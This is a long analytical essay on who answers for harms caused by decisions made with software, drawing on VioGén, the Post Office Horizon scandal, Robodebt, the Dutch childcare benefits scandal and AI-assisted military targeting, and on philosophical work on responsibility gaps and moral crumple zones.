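Hers was not an isolated case. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law cites a sample of 98 domestic homicide victims from 2010 to 2022, of whom VioGén had rated 55 at negligible or low risk. What this shows about VioGén's accuracy depends on how many women receive such ratings. Eticas says that only 3 per cent of women are rated at medium risk or above. If so, that group accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths, and women in it were about 25 times as likely to be killed by their partners as women with lower ratings. Eticas also says that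 one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it. If one in seven is the share rated at medium risk or above, the ratio falls to about five.

Both ratios are rough because they combine different samples and years, but by either one, VioGén distinguishes women in more danger from women in less. Most of the victims had low ratings because most of the women VioGén assesses have low ratings.

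People have to decide how much danger a woman must be in before the police protect her, because the score can't determine that. Eticas argues that the questionnaire undervalues psychological violence. Some victims' organisations go further and say that no woman who has just reported her partner is at low risk, because abusers treat the report as a challenge. Wherever the ministry draws the line between low and medium risk, it is deciding how to share out a limited number of police officers. The officer using the questionnaire sees only the resulting rating, and only 35 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed knew theirs. VioGén has techno-authority when people treat its rating as deciding who deserves protection.

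There is also a good case for the system. The Star says it has reduced repeat attacks overall, and AlgorithmWatch found hardly anyone outside the far right who thought Spain would be better off without it. The published evaluations are also fairly positive, although critics point out that the researchers behind them work on the tool with the government. Outsiders have had little chance to check. According to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the interior ministry did not take up Eticas's 2018 offer of a free, confidential internal audit. Eticas had to work from survivor interviews and public information, such as judicial data on murdered women, and could not establish the system's error rates.

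The current version, VioGén-2, has been in use since October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), and a new police protocol came into force on 1 July 2025. The old system had a level called "not appreciated" for women when it detected no particular risk to them. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model abolishes this level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. This changes the default for every officer at once, since women at the lowest level now get at least the measures attached to "low". It also adds to the workload of forces that were already following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3 per cent more than the year before.

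In March 2026, Madrid's regional government asked the national government to review VioGén-2 because the system had rated three of the last four women killed in the region as low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to show that the new version is worse. The "low" level now also includes women whom the old version would have rated below low, so more victims would have that label even if the predictions had not changed.

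### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters run local branches of the British Post Office, mostly as self-employed contractors. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Suppose a fault records an £8,000 cash delivery twice. The branch then appears to be £8,000 short, though no money is missing. The Post Office expected sub-postmasters to make up such shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them itself.

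The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. In the previous 11 years there had been only 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. An increase that large after a change of software was a good reason to examine the software, even though Horizon might have been exposing thefts that paper accounts had concealed.

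The base-rate problem in suspicion scoring can also arise in accounting. If software creates 60 false shortfalls in 600,000 balances and thieves cause another 30, two-thirds of the shortfalls are false, although the software is correct for 99.99 per cent of balances.

English courts nevertheless presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. Sub-postmasters had difficulty showing this because the records that might have revealed a fault belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

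Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed two things. There had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate, and the computer had to have been operating properly, or any fault had to have left the document unaffected. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that computers were working properly. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Commission for reasoning from simple devices such as breathalysers. A technician can test a breathalyser on a sample of known strength, but no single test can check a network of thousands of branches, where a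 fault may affect one branch on one night.

The old rule was not much of a safeguard either. An expert witness who commented on Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* recalled a case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer. The blog's author, the journalist Nick Wallis, adds that, as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. If so, it can't have persuaded juries directly, but it may still have affected trials by relieving the Post Office of the need to prove at the outset that Horizon worked. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* uses the trial of Seema Misra, whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010, to explain why sub-postmasters could not rebut the presumption. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in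 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. A different presumption would not have made the Post Office honest, but it would have given the defence grounds to insist on proof that Horizon worked.

Parliament overturned about 900 convictions by statute in May 2024 but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption and proposed limiting any reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of a plagiarism detector. The reform would exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

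In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords that section 69 be brought back, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew the amendment, and in March she also withdrew a milder one. It would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless nobody challenged the evidence or could reasonably do so.

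She withdrew the second amendment because the minister seemed willing to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, accepted that this approach might be right but said it leaves in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed in June that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter of common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so the rules probably could make prosecutors disclose more about their software but not abolish the presumption.

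Successive governments have defended the presumption on practical grounds. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes a former minister, Viscount Camrose, as saying that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden could impede prosecutors. Requiring an engineer's certificate for every text message would slow trials, but the minister's letter to Lord Arbuthnot, described in the March debate, weakens the argument. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output, yet as Arbuthnot said, criminal justice continues to function in both countries.

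The Post Office is still defending convictions based on older software. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* reports that in 2026 the Post Office decided to contest three appeals, two of them over Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon. The Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, says that, as the original prosecutor, it must follow the judicial system's rules. He has also told MPs that legislation should overturn such convictions as a group, as it did for Horizon.

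### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simpler mathematics than VioGén or Horizon. It sought to recover supposed welfare overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

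Benefit recipients had to report their earnings each fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. Officials compared the two. If they didn't match, and the recipient could not explain why or did not reply, the department could spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculate a debt from the result.

In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

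| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | A$125 |

The calculation shows an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all. She owes nothing.

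Averaging could also understate a dishonest claimant's debt. If another woman with the same job had claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights when she was working, and hidden her wages, she would owe the full A$7,150 she received, but averaging would put her debt at A$5,525. Averaging is accurate for someone with steady earnings, but people claim benefits largely because their earnings are not steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

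Anyone could have checked this by hand, and several people did. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017, when he found it hard to believe the department was doing it. By then the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and continue averaging everyone else's income. It stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaging in November 2019.

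Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but it sent out a figure and left people to disprove it with payslips that might be years old. People who had lost records when they moved house, or whose former employer had closed, might have to pay because they could not produce the paperwork.

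The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission made 57 recommendations, including one to create a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, and referred some people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter.

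Horizon was bookkeeping software, and Robodebt's central step was a division sum. Neither used machine learning. A computer's output can therefore override people's evidence without anyone being impressed by advanced AI. It can be enough that an institution accepts the output unless someone disproves it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model, trained on past claims for childcare benefit, to give new claims a risk score. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International investigated the model and reported that these officials could not see why a claim had scored highly. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality for this purpose was unlawful and discriminatory.

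The model influenced which parents came under scrutiny, but how much money they lost depended on how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and for years the tax authority treated this condition as all or nothing. For example, a mother might owe €2,000 of a €12,000 annual nursery bill, with the state paying the other €10,000. If she could show proof of payment for only €1,900, officials could demand the entire €10,000 back. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019.

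Officials made matters worse through decisions that did not depend on an algorithm. They suspended payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used. They also classed many parents as deliberately or grossly at fault, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month.

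If the tax authority had switched off the model and kept the all-or-nothing rule, it would still have ruined families, though perhaps different ones. If it had kept the model but reduced benefits in proportion to what was missing, a parent wrongly singled out would have faced an unjustified check and perhaps a small bill, and the discrimination would have remained. The model therefore contributed to determining who suffered, but much less to how badly they suffered.

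### Did officials defer, or did they want an excuse?

A sceptic could argue that none of this is about technology, because the officials had already decided what to do and used the computer as cover, much as Filler fears that commanders will. On this view, Australian ministers wanted savings, the Post Office wanted to recover its money and protect its reputation, and Dutch politicians wanted to look tough on fraud.

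One way to test whether people honestly trust a system or want an excuse is to look at what they did when they learned that its output was wrong. People who honestly trust it should change course, or at least stop to investigate, while those who want an excuse will carry on and may keep the correction quiet.

Robodebt's senior officials fit the second description well. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The department continued the scheme through three years of criticism and adverse rulings. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarks on how little interest there seems to have been in whether the scheme was legal, and on how far public servants went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The scheme's purpose also suggests that officials did not sincerely trust the numbers. If they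 had believed that averages showed what people were entitled to, they should have been as keen to find underpayments as overpayments.

The Post Office behaved similarly. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon. Some of its managers may have believed in the system at first, but that belief is a poor explanation for withholding evidence of faults.

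But an excuse works only if somebody accepts it. The jurors who convicted sub-postmasters had no savings target and no reputation to protect. They had to choose between a computer record and a person who could not explain it, and many chose the record. Deference better explains their verdicts, even though they also heard witnesses vouch for Horizon and did not hear about its known faults. The evidence from Robodebt's recipients is less clear. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, but many probably paid because they were frightened or had lost their payslips, not because they believed the figure.

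VioGén is the hardest case for the sceptic. Spain built it to protect women, and an officer gains little from a risk rating that is too low, apart from less work. But if the woman later dies, an officer who kept the rating is protected in the way Porter thought numbers protect weak officials, whether or not the officer trusts the software. An officer who keeps the rating would also satisfy a law requiring human oversight, at least on paper.

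Spain could test why officers keep the software's ratings by varying which decisions they have to explain. In some police stations, officers would give written reasons only when they raised a rating, and in others only when they kept one. If officers keep ratings because they believe the software, they should raise about as many in both groups. If they are mainly protecting themselves or avoiding paperwork, they would raise many more where they have to explain keeping a rating. The ministry would also need to track what happened to the women afterwards, because raising more ratings would be an improvement only if it identified women in real danger.

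Making the institution prove its claims would help under either explanation. If a benefits department had to obtain payslips before claiming a debt, it could not use an average as an excuse, and officials who trusted the average would soon discover that it was wrong. The extra checks would cost money, and some real overpayments would go unrecovered. Robodebt's designers avoided those costs by making people on benefits do the checking.

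## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

The Royal Commission on Robodebt could question ministers and officials, publish its verdict on them and refer some of them for possible legal action. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as this kind of relationship, in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

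The forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior or even a journalist. The consequences can be as formal as a prison sentence or as informal as having to answer in front of television cameras. Bovens requires only that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. Publishing documents isn't enough either, since nobody in particular has to examine them.

Being accountable is different from being responsible in the sense of deserving blame. A careless officer whom nobody ever questions is responsible but not accountable. A minister who resigns over a clerk's mistake has been accountable for something that was hardly her fault.

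### Where accountability can fail

Suppose software recommends a house as a target and the strike kills a family. Engineers trained the model, a contractor installed it, an analyst entered an old address, a commander set the casualty threshold and an officer approved the strike. Each can truthfully say the deaths also depended on the others. An inquiry that questions only the officer will learn only a small part of what happened.

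Contractors are especially hard to question. An army can order its own analyst to explain herself and discipline her if she refuses, but a contractor's engineer answers to his employer, whose duties depend on the contract. After the Minab strike, for instance, Palantir said finding errors in the military's data was not its job.

The people a forum does reach may be unable to explain the decision. The officer may know only that the software recommended the house. The software's designers may not know why either, because they can test a neural network's outputs but can't read what it has learned as they could a list of rules. The designers can still explain how they tested it, what error rate they found and why they thought that rate acceptable. A forum often needs this information most, since it wants to judge the decision to rely on the software.

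Questions are of little use without records, which the organisation under scrutiny usually holds and may keep secret, as the Post Office did with what it knew about Horizon's faults. Relatives of the dead may not even know that software was involved. The forum also needs a standard to judge by. If nobody decided beforehand how long a review should take or how many wrong targets were tolerable, the officer can reply that she did what everyone did. Finally, the consequences may not reach the people who could fix the problem. Dismissing the officer, for example, would not correct the old address in the database.

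### A strike in Iraq

On 2 February 2024, US forces began striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning software from Project Maven had helped identify the targets.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His family said he was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it. The US military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent the family a letter of condolence, which did not explain what had happened or say whether anyone would answer for it. His brother said the family had received no compensation.

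When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much less reassuring, because investigators who have no record of which strikes used AI will find no indication of it. Airwars, which had read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says they cover whether civilians were harmed and have not examined the technology used to select the target.

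The spokesperson was answering a question about one strike, though the statement is often cited as an admission about all of them. Even if the military had confirmed that it used AI, this would not show that the software caused al-Rawi's death. The car may have been the right target, and the planners may have failed to see him. But if the software had misidentified the car, it could have made the same mistake elsewhere that night, and nobody could check whether it had.

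In Bovens's terms, an actor gave a forum part of an explanation, and the forum could not test it. The missing information would be easy to keep. According to Airwars, the head of the US agency that runs Project Maven said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If the notice stayed with the target file until after the strike, an investigator could probably answer the journalists' question in minutes.

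### The responsibility gap

Missing records are a practical problem. Some philosophers argue that a harm can lack a responsible person even when the records are perfect. The best-known version comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
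2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling her what the machine will do. If it does that, she is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
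5. Society is not going to give up such machines, so it will have to face harms for which nobody is responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible. For the third step, Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Such lifts learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The manufacturer could not have predicted this mistake, and nobody in the building chose it.

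The fourth step is the weakest. Although the manufacturer could not predict that the lift would strand this executive on this day, it could predict that the lift would strand somebody eventually. People are regularly held responsible for taking risks whose exact results they could not foresee, such as speeding past a school. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, though it may be the one that matters most to a victim.

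The argument also covers fewer systems than its name suggests. Horizon and Robodebt did not learn, and engineers can train and test a targeting model, then freeze its parameters so that it doesn't change during use. Its makers still can't predict every output, but they can measure how often it is wrong, and commanders can decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

### Sparrow's argument about war

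Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. His premise is that a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians. He thinks this is the least respect an army owes the people it kills. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons, and in his view an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies like vermin.

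He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but it hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for anything else. Its designers built it to learn and make its own choices, so in Sparrow's view they are not responsible for this one. The commander who sent it is not responsible either, since she could not control what it chose. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow as saying that armies could insist on holding the officer responsible, but this would sometimes mean blaming officers for actions they could not control. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. If no one can be responsible for the killing, the condition isn't met, and using such weapons is wrong.

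Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He accepts that having a person approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem "in the short-to-medium term", though he expects the pressure for speed to remove that person eventually. He is therefore not arguing against the decision support systems that armies now use to choose targets.

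A responsibility gap could still arise with a decision support system, because of Matthias's first step. An officer who has 20 seconds for each target doesn't know the relevant facts, and so lacks the control that responsibility requires. But somebody set the pace, decided how many reviewers to employ and chose what they would see, so the conditions that excuse her are good evidence that her commanders are responsible.

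### The commanders who deploy the system

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's argument by comparing robots with child soldiers. A child soldier may understand enough to act for himself, but not enough to be fully responsible. The adults who armed and led him are still responsible for the killings, because they gave a weapon to someone unfit to use it. Simpson and Müller think the same is true of commanders and politicians who deploy a robot that is not fully competent.

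This seems right where the danger was foreseeable. Responsibility is harder to assign when a system's makers tested it properly and it kills the wrong person anyway. Simpson and Müller compare this to a bridge collapse. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, he is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and probably the inspector is too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years brings down a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. It depends on moral choices as well as engineering, since the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit.

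They therefore admit a smaller gap, in which people are responsible for a system but not to blame for a particular death. For example, a drug company might sell a malaria treatment knowing that up to one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate. The company is responsible for selling it, but may have done nothing wrong.

War makes this comparison uncomfortable because a patient takes the drug to protect himself, while a family in a bombed house gets no benefit from the attacker's software and never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller say that public authorities must regulate such systems, but the authority that sets the tolerance level for a weapon will usually be the government that wants to use it.

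A single case also can't show whether a system is within its tolerance level. Suppose an army accepts software on condition that it misidentifies no more than one target in 100. One misidentification that kills a family could fall within that limit, but 40 in 1,000 would exceed it. The reply to Sparrow works in practice only if someone has set a limit and is counting the mistakes.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Armies already divide responsibility among the general who plans an operation, the colonel who allocates the weapons and the lieutenant who uses them. Several people can be responsible for one death, so someone can still be to blame when many contributed. But each may have contributed so little that no penalty seems fair, and the people who sold or programmed the system may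 be outside the chain of command.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four gaps that writers often treat as one. They concern who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to other people, which officials answer to the public, and whether the people building and using a system recognise their duties beforehand. The distinction is useful because filling one gap can leave another open. An army might declare that a colonel is always to blame for a system's mistakes, but al-Rawi's family still wouldn't know why he died.

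Cases where nobody is to blame are probably rare among the systems covered here, because somebody nearly always chose to buy the software, limit the review or ignore a warning. Much more often, nobody finds out who made that choice.

### The moral crumple zone

When a decision made with a machine goes wrong, people may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

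One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Another case is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases people made real mistakes, but the design of the system had made those mistakes more likely.

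Devitt (2022) expects the same to happen in armies that use AI. She writes that the military cooks "good apples" by putting people in situations where they can't decide well. She predicts that society will punish operators because it wants someone to be accountable, while the people who build and deploy the system may escape punishment. On her account, people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. She also cites the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries tend to blame individuals for excessive civilian deaths that resulted from rules, training and procedures.

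Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people whom they blamed in imaginary cases where a car controlled partly by a human and partly by a machine killed a pedestrian. Their paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), reports that when only the human or only the machine made an error, participants blamed the one that erred more. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Many failures of human review also involve errors by both, because the software recommends the wrong thing and the person fails to notice.

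Prosecutors treated a real case similarly. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against operators' inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

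Armies don't always blame the operator. US Central Command cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. That was probably fair to the crew, but an investigation that clears the operator and then stops leaves nobody to answer for the rules or the training. Blaming people in general can also protect a product, whether or not anyone intends it. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* may well be right about Minab, but "humans" includes those who decided how staff would use the software.

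### Measuring a person's contribution

Investigators could spot a moral crumple zone more easily if they could measure how much a person contributed to the decisions she approved. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose such a measure for systems that sort cases into two classes. It covers causal responsibility, the person's own share in producing the result, not moral or legal blame.

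Their measure uses entropy, which is a number for how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Let *X* be the action the person chooses and *Y* the system's classification. Then

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the system's output. The score is 0 if the output completely determines her action and 1 if her action is independent of it.

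Suppose a system recommends attacking half of all possible targets and sparing the other half. An officer follows it 95 per cent of the time, and departs from it equally often in both directions. She attacks half the targets, so *H*(*X*) is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

Her score is therefore about 0.29. If she followed 99 per cent of the recommendations, it would be about 0.08.

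To test the measure, Douer and Meyer had 60 students play a quality inspector in a factory. On each trial, the students saw a rectangle and decided from its length whether the item was defective. A red or green light showed how the system had classified the item. The task was easy for half the students and hard for the others. Each student worked with both an accurate system (right 87 per cent of the time) and a poor one (69 per cent). The researchers then compared each group's score with the score of a person who made the best possible use of both the rectangle and the light.

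| Student's own ability | System | Score with ideal use | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Students with low ability should have left nearly the whole decision to the accurate system, but they kept almost half of it for themselves. They did worse than if they had ignored the rectangle and copied the light. So a higher responsibility score went with poorer decisions, as the track-record argument for deference would predict. Douer and Meyer conclude that giving a person a formal role does not ensure that she contributes meaningfully.

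The measure has a weakness as a test of judgement because its formula does not account for whether decisions were correct. An officer who presses the wrong button by accident in 5 per cent of cases scores 0.29, the same as one who rejects exactly the 5 per cent of recommendations that are wrong. An officer who tosses a coin for every target scores 1, the maximum. Random error raises the score, so the score needs to be read together with the officer's accuracy.

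The score can also be too low. An officer who investigates every target from scratch and reaches the same answer as a very good system 99 times in 100 scores 0.08, although she never deferred to it. Her score means that the results would have been much the same without her, whether or not she was doing her job.

Armies would have a further difficulty if they used this score for target lists. Software like the Gospel shows reviewers only the targets it recommends, so its recommendation, *Y*, never changes, and knowing it doesn't help an observer predict the reviewer's decision. An officer who approves 199 out of 200 targets would score 1, as if the software had no influence on her. To get a sensible score, the army would have to include the possible targets that the software discarded and she never saw. If the software discards as many targets as it recommends, and she approves 95 per cent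 of those it recommends, her score is about 0.14, half what it was when she could also order attacks on targets the software recommended sparing.

### What a court would need to prove

Courts do not use this kind of score. International law has separate rules for holding a commander criminally responsible for what her forces did and for holding a state responsible.

| | Command responsibility | State responsibility |
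|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A military commander | The state |
| What has to be proved | She had effective control of the forces, they committed crimes, she knew or should have known, and she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes | The conduct is attributable to the state and it breached one of the state's international obligations |
| Result | Criminal punishment | A duty to stop and to make reparation |

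The conditions for command responsibility in the table follow the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The United States has not joined the treaty. The statute also requires a link between the commander's failure to control her forces properly and their crimes.

AI makes it harder to prove that a commander's forces committed a crime, which command responsibility requires. For many war crimes, a prosecutor must show intent, such as an intention to attack civilians. An officer who approves a strike on a house because software identified it as a command post doesn't have that intention, however careless the approval was. The software can't commit a crime, so it can't count as the guilty subordinate. If nobody below the commander committed a crime, she can't be held liable under command responsibility, though she may still be guilty of a crime of her own if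 she ordered attacks knowing that the system could not tell fighters from civilians.

The commander's knowledge may be easier to prove. If she had read an internal assessment that one identification in ten was wrong, as Israeli officers alleged about Lavender, she could hardly claim that the mistakes surprised her. Proving that she failed to act depends partly on what her army expected of her, because skipping an optional check is easier to defend than breaking a rule. According to The Decoder, US doctrine treats one check on the intelligence behind a target as optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out before the strikes on Iran.

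Devitt cites Miller's argument that these duties should also determine how much control over a weapon is enough. A commander has to take reasonable measures to prevent violations, so she needs enough control to take them. She must understand what the weapon can and can't do, and limit where and for how long it operates. If many civilians are nearby, she may also need to supervise it more closely.

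A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying a guilty individual. It answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and it can't escape responsibility by showing that a computer made the mistake. The claimant must still prove that the attack broke a rule. A reasonable mistake may not break the rules on targeting, so the checks the forces made matter. Finding somewhere to bring the claim is often harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and a victim's family cannot bring one there.

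### The inspector general's review

All these routes depend on someone finding out which civilians died and why. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to improve how it does this, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of the 2025 financial year. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May 2026 that the Pentagon had fully met none of the 11 objectives.

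Some of the failures came before the Trump administration took office. Hiring was slow, and the committee in charge of the plan to improve accountability did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Even then it assigned some actions simply to "combatant commands", which left it unclear who was responsible for them. Still, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the rest.

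That month, senior officials proposed abolishing or shrinking much of the programme. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the DoD Inspector General found that parts of the department had stopped work on the programme anyway. The steering committee no longer met, and many specialists had left or moved to other jobs. The Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to start on 1 October 2025. Its designers meant it to help the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence carry out three of the nine purposes set for it by law. Congress had required the Pentagon to set up the center.

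The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have. Just Security reads the findings as showing that the Pentagon is breaking the law. It also notes concerns that the inspector general's office may not be politically independent. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the review was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

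The Joint Staff disputed several of the criticisms and said the department was still meeting its legal duties. The DoD Inspector General replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. The under secretary for policy did not accept that he needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law, and both of the review's recommendations remained unresolved.

An inspector general can expose a failure but generally has to leave the consequences to others, much like the audit offices Bovens describes. Congress has taken up the findings. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." His accusation is a judgement by a forum that can change the Army's budget, though it is not a court's finding.

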